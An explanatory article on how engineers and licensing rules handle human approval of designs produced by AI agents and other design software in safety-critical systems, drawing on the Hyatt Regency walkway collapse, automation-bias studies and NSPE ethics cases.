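# Human approval of automated design decisions in safety-critical systems

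## Automated design and the approval step

Human approval of automated design decisions means that an identified person accepts or refuses what design software has produced before anyone builds from it. Engineers have used computers for decades to calculate whether a part is strong enough. In bridges, aircraft, cars and power plants, software now also determines the shapes of parts, writes control code and drafts lists of what could go wrong. A person, called the approver, still takes the last step by recording an acceptance that releases all or part of a design.

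### Basic terms

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or cause severe damage. Knight, in *Safety Critical Systems* (2002), includes environmental damage and gives medical devices, aircraft flight control, weapons and nuclear systems as well-known examples. According to IEEE's explainer *Safety Critical*, there are special requirements for how engineers develop and verify such systems, and for the evidence they must produce before anyone uses them.

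A requirement is a condition the design must meet. It may be a number, such as the load a part must carry, or a sentence in a regulation. Some requirements cannot be checked by calculation, and Tan (2026) notes in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* that competent experts may legitimately disagree about whether a design meets one. A design decision is any choice that fixes something about the product, such as a material, a wall thickness or the order in which two valves close. Verification means checking that the design meets its stated requirements. A design can pass verification and still be dangerous if somebody left a requirement out.

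Verification produces evidence. Approval is a recorded decision that someone makes based on that evidence. Accountability is the duty to explain the decision afterwards and bear the consequences if it was wrong.

Approving a design is a different job from supervising a machine in use. A pilot watching an autopilot, or an operator in a reactor control room, oversees a running system and may have only seconds to step in. The approver works before the system is built, and can usually ask for another calculation, send the design back or refuse it. A pilot's mistake affects one flight, whereas an error the approver misses goes into every aircraft built to that design and may stay hidden for years.

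### Four kinds of design tool

For an approver, the useful thing to know about a tool is what it leaves for people to do.

**Analysis software** leaves the most to the engineer, because it predicts how a design will behave but does not produce the design. The finite element method, the most common technique for structures, divides a part into many small pieces and uses simple equations to approximate how each piece deforms. A computer solves these equations together to calculate the displacements and stresses throughout the part. The engineer still supplies the shape, the loads, the supports and the mesh (the division into pieces), and interprets the results. Tan distinguishes the correctness of the solver (whether the software solves its equations properly) from the adequacy of the model (whether those were the right equations for the engineering question).

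Tan analysed an aluminium wing spar using three successively finer meshes. As the number of elements increased from 3,218 to 12,152 and then 47,046, the highest stress at the clamped corner of the flange rose from 255 to 299 and then 340 megapascals (MPa). The solver recorded no errors or warnings, and an engineer had to decide how to interpret the rising stress.

**Optimisers** go further and pick the dimensions, or even the overall shape. The engineer specifies a quantity to minimise, often mass, and limits such as a maximum stress under each load. The software tries many candidates and keeps the best one that meets the limits. Some optimisers remove material from a solid block until only the useful parts remain, while others adjust the sizes of members in a fixed layout. In *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design*, Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026) used one of each in sequence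 to design a floating wind-turbine foundation. The engineer still chooses the objective, limits and load cases. Omitting a load is serious because the optimiser will remove material needed only for that load.

**Code generators with fixed behaviour** translate an engineer's design, typically a block diagram of a controller, into program code. The same diagram, generator version and settings produce the same code every time. The engineer must still decide whether the diagram captures the requirement and what the controller should do when a sensor fails. The generator can also contain faults and will repeat them, so repeatable output is not necessarily correct. But repeatability lets engineers study the tool once and apply what they learn to later uses.

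**AI agents** are large language models connected to software that lets them run programs, check the results and revise their work. They can draft geometry, simulation code or a list of hazards from a plain-language request, and they already do this fairly well. In *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry*, Gerstmayr, Weyrer and colleagues (2026) asked models to build simulations of machines from written descriptions. The strongest succeeded on 91.4% of the tasks with rigid parts, but parts that bend were considerably harder. In *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026) at Idaho National Laboratory used GPT-4o, now an old model, to draft one chapter of a reactor facility's preliminary safety analysis. Specialists judged it an acceptable first draft and expected this kind of drafting to halve the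 work of writing the document.

It is harder to say what an agent leaves to the engineer, because an agent can fill in missing inputs itself. The other tools stop when an input is missing, or at least have a known list of inputs that someone must supply.

### Why AI agents differ from earlier tools

Engineering automation has historically relied on deterministic logic, in which the same input gives the same output. *DUCTILE* (2026), a paper on AI agents in engineering analysis, describes agents as departing from this. It also treats their occasional errors and their ability to handle the irregularities of real design work as aspects of the same property, which suggests that any agent with this ability will also make some errors.

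Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) measured the variation between runs in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* by running each agent five times on each of 17 finite element programming tasks. An agent built on Claude Opus 5 had a 96.5% chance of producing correct code at least once in three tries, but only a 77.1% chance of getting it right all three times. The gap can be much wider on a single task. If an agent succeeds in three runs out of five, every set of three runs includes a success, so it scores 100% on the first measure. Only one of the ten possible sets consists entirely of successes, so it scores 10% on the second. An approver normally sees the product of one run, so the chance of getting all three right is the more important figure. A pair of agents, one writing code and the other testing it, reached 88.8% on that measure.

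Agents' output also reads fluently whether or not it is right. Hamdi and colleagues observe that a program can run without errors and give plausible results while carrying out the wrong computation. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) reports that only 19% to 37% of the hazard scenarios the models wrote were valid. HAZOP is a standard method in which a team works through a process plant asking what would happen if, say, a flow stopped or a pressure rose. The models tested belong to an earlier generation, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. Still, a worksheet with a third of its rows valid has the same columns and the same confident sentences as a good one.

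Omissions are even harder to see. *MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a request to simulate a cube under compression that stated neither the cube's size nor its material. The model returned a complete 193-line script for a steel cube with 10 mm sides. Every value was reasonable, but none came from the person asking. When the same request went through a stage that required a complete specification, the system returned a list of points to settle, including the edge length, material, load and supports.

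Hazard lists raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) used five models, most of them now old, to look for unsafe control actions, which are commands that could cause harm if a controller gives them, withholds them or times them badly. The systems were an emergency brake for cars, an infusion pump and the automatic landing of a drone. The average number of unsafe actions found per system ranged from 45 to 183, depending on the model. A longer list is not necessarily better, but the reader of a list of 45 cannot tell from it what is missing. The counts varied this much even though the tool created a slot for every combination of controller, command and type of error, so that a model could not silently skip a type. The slots depended on the controllers and commands that the model had already named, which probably explains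 much of the spread.

Human designers also vary and forget things. They differ from automated ones partly in habit, because an engineer who does not know how big the cube is will usually ask or write the assumption down. *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to Reliable Hazard Identification*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, proposes building that habit into the workflow. The institute considers free-form hazard lists hard to trace and review, so its tool pauses at set points for an engineer to confirm or correct the draft.

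### From requirement to released drawing

As an example, suppose a bracket holds a pump to the frame of an aircraft. The numbers here are invented, but the arithmetic is standard engineering practice. A systems engineer writes a requirement that the bracket must carry a sideways force of 2,000 newtons at the end of an 80 mm arm, with the stress in the arm below 180 MPa. A lead engineer approves this requirement, and all the later steps depend on it.

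A designer gives the requirement to an AI agent, which proposes an arm 40 mm tall and 12 mm thick. For a plain rectangular arm, the bending stress at the fixed end is

σ = 6FL / (bh²)

where F is the force, L the length of the arm, h the size of the cross-section in the direction of the force and b its size in the other direction. The force acts sideways, so h is 12 mm and b is 40 mm, and the stress comes to about 167 MPa. The bracket passes, though without much to spare.

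Suppose instead that the agent's simulation applies the force downward. Then h is 40 mm and b is 12 mm, and the stress is only 50 MPa. The part seems far too heavy, so an optimiser set to save mass will thin it. At 3.5 mm the downward stress is still only 171 MPa, and the thin arm passes. Under the real sideways force, its calculated stress is about 1,960 MPa, nearly eleven times the limit, and the arm would fold. The software would report no fault, because each calculation was correct for the load entered.

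Mistaking the direction of a load is a typical error. *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (2026) lists it, along with confusing span with total length, as a failure peculiar to language models. The paper's design system draws the structure with its supports and loads, then waits for the user to confirm the drawing before calculating anything. Lei and colleagues also use pictures, since the direction of a load is hard to judge from numbers, but in their system the agent inspects the picture instead of the user.

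The checker has to catch the error in the bracket. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, requires that people other than the original designers verify a design, for example by a design review, an alternate or simplified calculation, or a test. The formula above is a simplified calculation that takes a few minutes. It shows that the bracket is too thin, provided the checker takes the direction of the force from the requirement and not from the agent's report. *Configuration Management* (2003), a US Department of Energy (DOE) standard, calls for the independent checker to confirm the design inputs and constraints as well as the calculations.

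The approver comes last, with the requirement, the drawing, the calculations and the checker's record to hand. Repeating the whole check is not the task. The approver decides whether the evidence is good enough, whether anyone has left a question open, and whether this revision of the drawing may go to the workshop. (In North America, an engineer who seals a drawing must also have had responsible charge of the work, meaning a sufficient degree of control over it.) Companies name and combine the signatures in different ways, but a typical division looks like this:

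| Signature | Who gives it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement approved | Lead engineer | The force, its direction and the stress limit are the right ones |
| Prepared | Designer who used the tool | The tool had the right inputs, and the drawing agrees with its result |
| Checked | Engineer who did not produce the design | The inputs match the requirement, and the calculations are complete and correct |
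| Approved | Approver | The evidence is sufficient, and this revision may go to manufacture |

The agent proposed the thickness, but the table has no line for the agent. By signing as preparer, the designer adopts a choice that another person would once have had to make and could have explained. The approver's signature is also limited. Tan states that human release gives a design authority but does not make it correct.

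When software does the proposing, the approval task runs roughly in this order:

1. Settle who may approve the design.
2. Decide which design steps need a human decision.
3. For each tool, either show formally that engineers can rely on it for the intended use, or check what it produces each time.
4. Review the design, without letting the tool's answer settle the matter in advance.
5. Sign, or refuse to.
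6. Approve again when the design, the requirement or the tool changes.
7. Answer for the decision if the design fails.

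## Why a named person answers for the design

Customers can already sue a company over what it builds, courts can fine it and regulators can shut it down. There are several distinct reasons usually given for also making a named engineer answer for the design. Someone must be able to explain the choice, and a person with something to lose takes more care. A licence certifies the engineer's competence, and one person must have the authority to refuse approval. Injured people also need someone to hold to account, since nobody can penalise a tool.

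An organisation could satisfy some of these, and is usually better able than an individual to pay compensation. The case for an individual rests mainly on competence, the power to refuse, and the gaps in responsibility that arise when many people share the work. The hotel walkway collapse in Kansas City, Missouri, is the standard example of such a gap.

### One rod or two

On 17 July 1981 two walkways fell into the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency Hotel, killing 114 people. They had hung from steel rods attached to the roof, the fourth-floor walkway directly above the second-floor one. The rods passed through hollow steel beams under each walkway, and a nut beneath each beam held it up.

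In the original design, each rod ran unbroken from the roof, through the fourth-floor beam, to the second-floor beam. Texas A&M University's *The Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (2017) quotes the official figure of 20.3 kips (20,300 pounds of force, or 90 kilonewtons) for the load, P, that each walkway would put on each connection between beam and rod. At the fourth floor, the walkway pushes the beam down with force P, and the nut pushes it up with the same force. The second-floor walkway also pulls on the rod with force P, but the rod carries that load straight to the roof, so none of it passes through the fourth-floor beam.

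The steel fabricator, Havens Steel Company, replaced each rod with two to avoid cutting a screw thread along the full length of a single rod. The upper rod ran from the roof to the fourth-floor beam. The lower rod ran from the same beam, four inches to the side, down to the second floor. The fourth-floor beam now had to carry both its own walkway and the one hanging from it. Only the nut on the upper rod held the beam up, so that nut had to support the combined load of 2P, or 40.7 kips.

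Two people are hanging from a rope. If the lower one lets go and grabs the other's ankles, the rope carries the same weight as before, but the upper person's hands carry twice as much.

| Part | Load with one rod | Load with two rods |
|---|---|---|
| Rod above the fourth floor | 2P | 2P |
| Rod below the fourth floor | P | P |
| Second-floor connection | P | P |
| Fourth-floor connection | P | 2P |

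Three of the four loads stay the same, which may be why the change looked harmless.

The connection was too weak even before the change. The building code required it to hold at least 1.67 times the design load, or 33.9 kips. In laboratory tests, such connections failed at about 20.5 kips on average, roughly 60% of the requirement. With two rods, the requirement doubled to about 68 kips but the strength did not change, so the walkways as built could carry little more than their own weight. The National Bureau of Standards' *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982) concluded that the original arrangement, although it violated the code, would have held the people on the walkways that evening.

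### How the change passed review

Jack Gillum, president of the structural engineering firm G.C.E. International, put his professional seal on the structural drawings, and Daniel Duncan ran the project from day to day. On 16 February 1979 the firm received 42 shop drawings, the detailed drawings from which a fabricator makes the steel. They included the version with two rods. The firm returned them ten days later with its review stamp, and the contractor and the architect also stamped them.

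Rechtien (2014) writes in *The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited* that the drawings got only a technician's check of sizes and materials. Neither Gillum nor Duncan reviewed them, although the firm's policy called for a fuller check of any connection whose failure would bring down the structure. Havens testified that it had telephoned the firm for approval of the change, and the firm denied receiving the call. Duncan later assured the architects that the new connection was safe without doing the calculation that would have shown whether it was.

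Part of the lobby roof collapsed during construction that October, giving the firm a second chance to check the design. Gillum promised the owner a thorough design check, and the firm promised to check every steel connection in the structure. The commission that later heard the disciplinary case found that Gillum had not carried out the review and had misled the owner and architect about it.

The engineers' main defence was that designing the connection had been the fabricator's job. In *Duncan v. Missouri Bd. for Architects, Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors* (1988), the Missouri Court of Appeals accepted that, by custom, a structural engineer could leave a connection to the fabricator and would signal this by the way he drew it. Duncan testified that he had intended to do so. But his final drawings left out the loads he had noted on his preliminary sketches, and Havens, the fabricator,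 mistook them for a finished design because they looked like one. Both firms had engineers who could have designed the connection properly, and each believed that the other had done so.

Missouri's licensing board revoked both engineers' licences and the firm's certificate, and the court upheld the decision. It rejected the defence because, under the state's licensing statute, Gillum had accepted responsibility for the whole engineering project by sealing the plans without qualification. That included the connections, "whether he in fact designs them himself or not". He remained legally responsible even if the fabricator customarily did the work. He did not have to do every calculation personally, but the commission found him grossly negligent because he had neither reviewed the drawing nor made sure that someone else had.

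### Which reasons need an individual

Compensating injured people is mostly a job for organisations, because a firm can carry more insurance than an employee and will often outlast the employee's career. But firms can go bankrupt, as several did after the Hyatt collapse. Besides compensation, some victims want a person to explain in public what happened.

The need for sanctions rules out holding the tool responsible, but it does not settle whether a person or a company should be. Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs (2024), in *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms*, argue that an algorithm cannot answer for a decision because it is not autonomous, voluntary or conscious in the philosophical sense. Even without that argument, a company can withdraw a faulty tool, but the tool has no licence or savings to lose. A company can lose its right to practise, as G.C.E. did when Missouri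 took away its certificate along with the two engineers' licences. The advantage of punishing an individual is that the penalty follows that person to the next employer, but its reach is limited. According to Texas A&M University, both engineers went on to practise in other states.

An organisation can explain a design if it keeps good records, and it may have to, since the engineer could be retired or dead by the time anyone asks. But records cover only the questions their writers anticipated, and they may be unavailable. The investigators of the Hyatt collapse asked for the original structural calculations and never obtained them. Requiring one person to be able to explain the design *before* release is useful because that person has to understand it first. This matters more with an AI agent. In the earlier steel cube example, nobody could have explained the 10 mm edge, because nobody had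 chosen it.

Competence belongs more clearly to individuals. NSPE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a position statement from the US society of licensed engineers, says that licensing ensures qualifications, experience, commitment and accountability, and asks for the same standards for people who design or oversee AI systems that directly affect public safety. Firms can hold certificates too, but G.C.E. had to name an individual in charge to hold one, and it named Gillum. A licence is a minimum and does not guarantee good work. Gillum had been licensed since 1968, while Duncan was licensed on 27 February 1979, one day after the firm returned the shop drawings.

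The authority to refuse a design also needs a person, though not strictly just one. Software can apply a company's rule that rejects any part stressed beyond a limit, but the rule will not reject a part for a reason that nobody foresaw. A committee could, but its members may each wait for someone else to object, and a vote can overrule the one correct objection. At the Hyatt, the architect's log for 30 October 1979 mentions a report that steelworkers were refusing to work on one of the walkways because of a remark by the team inspecting the lobby's connections. The steelworkers could stay off the walkway, but withdrawing the drawing was up to the engineers, who did not do so.

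### Does accountability make people more careful?

*Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) tested whether people rely less blindly on an automated aid when they expect to answer for their performance. Automation bias is the tendency to accept such an aid's output, or to miss what it fails to flag. Students did a simulated flying task with an aid that sometimes erred, and the experimenters varied what the students were accountable for. Those accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer automation-bias errors than students who were accountable for nothing.

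In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes a related experiment that measured the problem when nobody imposed accountability. Eighty students each handled 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students had an aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

- **Missed events:** students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six.
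- **Wrong instructions:** students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of the six, although the other instruments contradicted them and the experimenters had said that those instruments were always right.

On average, the students guessed that the aid's instructions were right 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, but they followed it anyway. The aid also improved their results, since students who had it handled about 89 of the 100 events correctly, against 84 for those without it. An approver with a good design tool is in a similar position, because the tool improves most results but makes its own errors harder to catch.

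The results for professional pilots were less encouraging. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put pilots of modern airliners through simulated flights and told some of them that they would have to account for what they did. The instruction had no significant effect, but pilots who felt more accountable performed better. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports that both students and commercial pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. This correlation may exist only because careful people are more likely to feel accountable. Pilots also answer for every real flight, so an experimenter's instruction may have added little to the accountability they already felt.

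Engineers who seal drawings resemble the pilots more than the students. They already work under a standing duty, so one more signature may not change their habits. A decision aid may even weaken their sense of that duty. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* argues that such an aid can become a "moral buffer" that distances its user from the consequences.

There is little other evidence. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports on 52 students who identified targets with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. The less reliable aid led to more errors, but not among students who were accountable. Wilkins (2019) reviewed the field in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* and found only that study and the one by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick. In both, a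 researcher was present as an authority figure, and nobody knew how long the effect would last. Wilkins told 20 people that he would interview them after a computer game and told another 20 that he was not collecting data. The two groups played differently, but those expecting an interview did not rate themselves significantly better prepared to justify their decisions.

A much longer trial suggests that the effect can persist. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* followed more than a thousand forecasters for ten months. The accountable ones were more accurate, and their lead grew over time. Those held accountable for accuracy did better than those held accountable for following a good method. Here too, it is doubtful that the result transfers to engineering. A forecaster soon learns whether a prediction came true, but a structural engineer may wait decades for a load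 that tests a beam, and most beams are never tested this way.

None of these experiments involved engineers approving designs. An approver has days to check rather than the seconds the students had, which should make checking easier. But the students already had the contradicting gauge on their screen, while an approver often has to work out the figure that contradicts the design. Accountability probably encourages checking when people feel accountable and have the time and information to check. The evidence does not show that adding a signature line makes them feel accountable.

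### Many hands

Hundreds of people work on a large design, and none of them understands all of it. Critics of naming one approver therefore say that this person's responsibility is a fiction. The approver relies on specialists, who rely on suppliers, who rely on software, so holding one person responsible for the whole design can mean blaming them for decisions they did not control. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. When enough people contribute to an outcome, it may not be any one person's doing.

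The best argument for naming someone is that divided responsibility can leave gaps. Bellenguez and colleagues observe that some matters are left to neither the people who build decision software nor the people who use it, because each group assumes the other is handling them. The Hyatt connection closely fits this pattern. Three organisations stamped the drawing, but more stamps would not have helped if each reviewer had assumed that the connection was someone else's work. No one had the duty to ask who had calculated it and to hold the drawing back until there was an answer.

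On this view, the approver makes sure that every part has an owner and looks hardest at the places where one person's work meets another's, without claiming to have designed everything. Several people can still share the responsibility if they divide it in writing. The stated purpose of one rule in the Missouri Code of State Regulations is to clarify what each engineer is responsible for when a project has more than one. The Missouri Revised Statutes' *Personal seal, how used* also lets an engineer attach a sealed statement that lists the documents the seal covers and disclaims the rest. This is fairer than making one engineer answer for everything, but it could recreate the old gap if two engineers each disclaimed the same connection, so someone still has to compare the statements.

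Naming a responsible person does not guarantee that the design gets checked. The Hyatt project had a named engineer with a licence and a seal, and the company had a sensible policy, but nobody did the calculation and the walkways fell. Having a named engineer did make it possible to say afterwards who had failed. Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* warns of the same weakness in AI-assisted decisions, where a person can be formally responsible while relying too heavily on the machine's output.

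Automated design adds another contributor, which can leave new gaps in responsibility. When the agent's model applied the load to the pump bracket in the wrong direction, the lead engineer could reasonably say that the requirement was right, and the designer that the software had reported no fault. Both could be correct and the bracket would still fold, unless someone had the job of comparing the requirement with the model.

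## Who may approve a design

A licence like Gillum's shows that an engineer may approve some kinds of design. Under North American licensing law, whether the engineer may approve a particular design depends on whether they are in responsible charge of it. (Aviation regulators instead delegate some approvals to people they have authorised.) The authorities disagree about whether an engineer who first sees a design when it is finished can be in responsible charge of it. The disagreement matters more now that AI agents can produce finished designs.

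### California's question test

California judges responsible charge partly by whether engineers can answer questions about their decisions. Section 404.1 of the California Code of Regulations, *Responsible Charge*, is binding on the state's licensed engineers. It first defines the decisions an engineer must control as those that could create a hazard to life, health, property or public welfare. In the earlier example, the thickness of the pump bracket would be one of these decisions, but its colour normally would not.

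The engineer must have "made, or reviewed and approved" these decisions. The engineer need not have drawn the part or run the calculation.

To show control over a design, the engineer who signs it must be able to answer questions from licensed engineers fully competent in the same field. The answers must be detailed enough to leave little doubt about the signer's technical knowledge. Questions might cover the design criteria, the method of analysis, the materials, the manufacturing method or the cost of alternatives. The signer must show enough knowledge to have made or approved the decision, but does not have to persuade the questioners that it was the best one. The signer must also be able to explain how far this control extended and how it worked in practice.

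For the bracket, an examiner might ask why the arm is 12 mm thick. An engineer who understood the design could reply that the force acts sideways, the bending stress is 167 MPa against a limit of 180 MPa, and an arm thinner than about 11.6 mm would exceed that limit. "The agent proposed 12 mm and the simulation passed" would be a poor answer, because anyone who had read the agent's report could give it. The examiner could then ask which way the force acts, and how the engineer knows, to find out whether anyone had compared the simulation with the requirement.

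The California rule also lets engineers join a project late. If the original engineer becomes unavailable, or if a project adapts an earlier design to a new site, a successor can take responsible charge by exercising the same control and passing the same test. An engineer who modifies part of a colleague's design needs to be in charge of only that part and whatever the change affects. In both cases, the original engineer generally remains responsible for the original work. Both provisions assume an original engineer, but a design that came straight from a tool may not have had one.

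### Reviewing a design after it is finished

*Responsible Charge*, a position statement by the engineers' society NSPE, is stricter. It requires the engineer to be actively engaged in the work "from conception to completion" and to make the engineering decisions personally or direct the people who make them. Reviewing documents that someone else has prepared, without involvement in the design, is not enough.

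Some binding rules also emphasise how a design is prepared. The Wisconsin Administrative Code defines responsible charge as "direct, personal, active supervision and control of the preparation of plans" and other documents. In *Opinion 2016 Sealing of AV Drawings* (2016), the Alabama Board of Licensure for Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors considered plans drawn by a consultant. The board concluded that an engineer may revise and seal another engineer's design, but may not seal a design unless a licensed engineer originally prepared it or directly supervised its preparation.

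NSPE's *Responsible Charge and Sealing Drawings*, Case 20-2 of its ethics board, shows how a qualified and careful reviewer can still fail this test. A public agency hired a firm to draw plans for repairing its underground pipes. The firm's engineer was competent to design the repairs and had reviewed the drawings, but the agency had made all the design decisions for each stretch of pipe and had never shared its data on the pipes' condition. The ethics board concluded that the engineer could not ethically seal the drawings. A similar problem could arise if a client sent an engineer an AI agent's design without the data the agent had used.

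Suppose a supplier sends an engineer a finished bracket design produced by an AI agent. Under California's rule, the engineer could plausibly approve it after studying it closely enough to answer the examiner's questions. That might take a long time, because the engineer would have to work out the reasons for design choices that the agent may not have explained. Under NSPE's position, no amount of review would be enough. The engineer would have to reopen the design, set the loads and limits, and direct any further work, perhaps with the same agent. Alabama's reasoning also suggests that the engineer should refuse to approve the design, although the board was considering a human consultant and did not decide whether an engineer who runs an AI agent has "done" the design.

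A drawing does not show a load that nobody considered, and the engineer who drew up the list of loads is better placed to notice that one is missing, which favours NSPE's position. The Hyatt case favours California's. Gillum's firm was involved in the project throughout, yet neither he nor Duncan could have justified the connection. Asking them California's questions would have exposed that in a few minutes, whereas checking a record of attendance at design meetings would not.

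Early involvement probably matters most when somebody sets the requirements, loads and limits that the tool must work to. A company that appoints its approver before then avoids most of the disagreement. The approver can meet NSPE's condition by directing the work, and can answer California's questions much more easily.

### A checked report and unchecked plans

NSPE's ethics board applied the concept of responsible charge to AI in Case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. NSPE's newsletter, *PE Matters*, announced it among five new cases in September 2025.

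Engineer A, an experienced environmental engineer, had to design changes to the groundwater infrastructure at a site and write a report on a contaminant in the groundwater there. Engineer B, a mentor who had since retired, used to check Engineer A's drafts. Without that help, Engineer A used AI software to draft the report and an AI-assisted drafting tool to produce preliminary plans and specifications. The drafting tool was new to the market and to Engineer A.

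Engineer A checked the report thoroughly, comparing its key facts with journal articles and searching the web for copied phrases, but gave the plans only a cursory review and made a few adjustments to suit the site. The client found the report satisfactory, though it read as if two people had written it. The client sent the plans back after finding misaligned dimensions and missing key safety features that local regulations required.

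The ethics board reached three conclusions:

- **The report:** using AI was partly ethical. Engineer A was competent and had checked the text properly, but had uploaded the client's private information without permission and had left out the necessary technical citations.
- **The plans:** using the drafting tool was not unethical in itself. Engineer A acted unethically by failing to maintain responsible charge over the tool and its output before sealing the plans and giving them to the client.
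- **Disclosure:** Engineer A had no professional or ethical duty to tell the client about the AI unless the contract required it, although the board encouraged engineers to consider doing so when AI plays a significant role.

The board's conclusion on disclosure is hard to reconcile with its discussion, where it argues that AI had shaped both documents so much that the duty to give credit warranted disclosure. Disclosing the use of AI is the safer choice for an engineer.

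The board compared using AI to directing an engineering intern. The engineer sets the guidelines and constraints, challenges the recommendations, and accepts the result only after understanding it. The comparison is useful, but an intern can usually say which parts were guesses, while the agent in the earlier steel cube example supplied a size and a material without marking them as assumptions.

The case does not settle the dispute about late review. The board quoted NSPE's stricter definition, but Engineer A had supplied the information for both documents and had been involved from the start. The two documents differed mainly in how carefully Engineer A checked them. The board therefore did not have to decide whether an equally careful check could justify sealing a design that the engineer first saw when it was complete.

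### The cases behind the decision

Much of the reasoning is older than AI agents. In Case 86-2, NSPE's ethics board considered a chief engineer who sealed his staff's plans without reviewing them in detail, because his firm had too many projects and he trusted the people he had hired. The board found this unethical, and its strict wording suggested that engineers had to personally prepare every drawing they sealed. Many engineers objected that nobody in a large firm worked that way.

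The board softened its position in Case 90-6, NSPE's *Use Of Cadd System*, which concerned computer-assisted drafting and design. It decided that an engineer could seal drawings made with such a system, even by other people, if the engineer was competent, took full responsibility, directed the work and reviewed the drawings "in some detail". The board worried that engineers would use the software as a "crutch or substitute for judgement". An engineer who had previously had good results with the system might be tempted to adopt a solution without fully understanding it, which fits the description of automation bias. The board expected AI to follow soon.

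Case 90-6 is more permissive than NSPE's later position statement, which a note in Case 20-2 says "goes further". An engineer can therefore cite NSPE in support of either a detailed review or involvement throughout. An engineer can meet both standards by directing the work and reviewing it, which NSPE also expected in Case 90-6.

NSPE's Case 98-3, *Use Of CD-ROM For Highway Design*, is about competence. A chemical engineer with no experience of designing facilities bought a CD-ROM advertised as a way to design any construction project by pointing and clicking, then began offering design services. The ethics board found this unethical and compared it to buying a certificate from a diploma mill, since the engineer was in effect "self-certifying" competence by owning a product.

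An AI agent is far more capable than a CD-ROM of standard designs and will often design a good highway. The objection still applies to the approver, who must recognise when a design is bad. In Case 24-2, the ethics board distinguished Engineer A from the chemical engineer. Engineer A knew the subject and could have found the missing safety features, but did not look carefully enough.

### What licensing boards advise about AI

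Unlike NSPE, licensing boards can take away an engineer's licence, but most of what they have published about AI is also advice. NCEES, the national council of US licensing boards, adopted Position Statement 6.10 in 2025 and urged its members to develop their own guidelines or rules. The Idaho Board of Licensure of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent the statement to its licensees in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), noting that Idaho had not adopted it into law or rule.

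The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024) treats AI as one more software tool and concludes that the existing rules are adequate. North Carolina's licensing board gives more detailed advice in *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025), based on a binding rule that nobody may seal work unless they were in responsible charge of it. In Canada, Newfoundland and Labrador's regulator, PEGNL, issued the *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026). Engineers who do not follow this guideline could face discipline.

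| Guidance | Part the engineer must play | How to check the output | Competence and records |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCEES, 2025 | Oversee and validate all critical processes | Make independent checks before using it | Stay within one's own field; document methods, data and assumptions |
| Texas board, 2024 | Oversee and review the software's work | Confirm that it is complete, accurate and consistent with accepted principles | Already be competent in the subject |
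| North Carolina board, 2025 | Control the inputs; review work in progress and the final product | Be able to reproduce it without AI | Already be competent in the subject; keep inputs, outputs and validation records |
| PEGNL, 2026 | Review, challenge and approve critical decisions | Verify it independently | Understand the tool and its limits; record its version and the checks made |

All four expect the engineer to know the subject without the tool's help, which follows the reasoning of Case 98-3. They differ more on what counts as a sufficient check.

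North Carolina's condition that the engineer be able to reproduce the output is the most demanding, and its meaning is not obvious. An engineer can easily repeat the stress calculation for the bracket by hand, but not an optimiser's search through thousands of shapes, and an AI agent may not produce the same design twice. A workable reading is that the engineer must be able to show by other means that the chosen design meets the requirements. But the guideline calls for reproducing the output itself, so a cautious engineer in North Carolina might avoid using AI for a shape that no other method could produce.

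PEGNL gives the most attention to competence with the tool. Before using a tool, an engineer must read its documentation, assess whether it suits the task and get training if necessary. Because engineers cannot inspect the internal logic of most language models, PEGNL expects closer human review. An engineer must also tell clients when AI materially influences the work, which NSPE's ethics board stopped short of requiring.

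Raybon, executive director of Florida's engineering board, writes in a column that under state law only a licensed engineer in responsible charge can take responsibility for engineering work. Raybon also asks whether an engineer can "truly 'review and approve' something produced by an algorithm", but does not answer. According to NSPE's announcement of its October event, *AI and the Licensed Engineer* (2026), a working group was still gathering views on how AI agents affect engineers' obligations.

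### Proposed rules in 2026

California's Senate Bill 1011, introduced in February 2026, would have required electricity and gas utilities to get a licensed engineer's approval whenever a high-risk automated system produced an "engineering decision". The term covered decisions about the design and operation of circuits, substations and pipelines.

An analysis for the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications, *SB 1011* (2026), objected that the bill would also cover much older automation. A recloser, for example, cuts the power when it detects a fault on a line and restores it if the fault was temporary. Waiting for a person to approve each action would defeat its purpose. This is a good objection to requiring approval during operation, but a weak one to requiring approval of a design, because the approver usually has days to decide.

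An amended version in April dropped the requirement for a licensed engineer. Instead it set four conditions for the people reviewing AI output, as the text in the California Board for Professional Engineers, Land Surveyors, and Geologists' *Meeting of the Board for Professional Engineers, Land Surveyors, and Geologists* (2026) packet shows:

- They have relevant expertise.
- They have enough information, time and access to data to evaluate the output.
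- They can reject, change or postpone it without suffering for it.
- No workflow, performance target or operational pressure makes rejection impractical.

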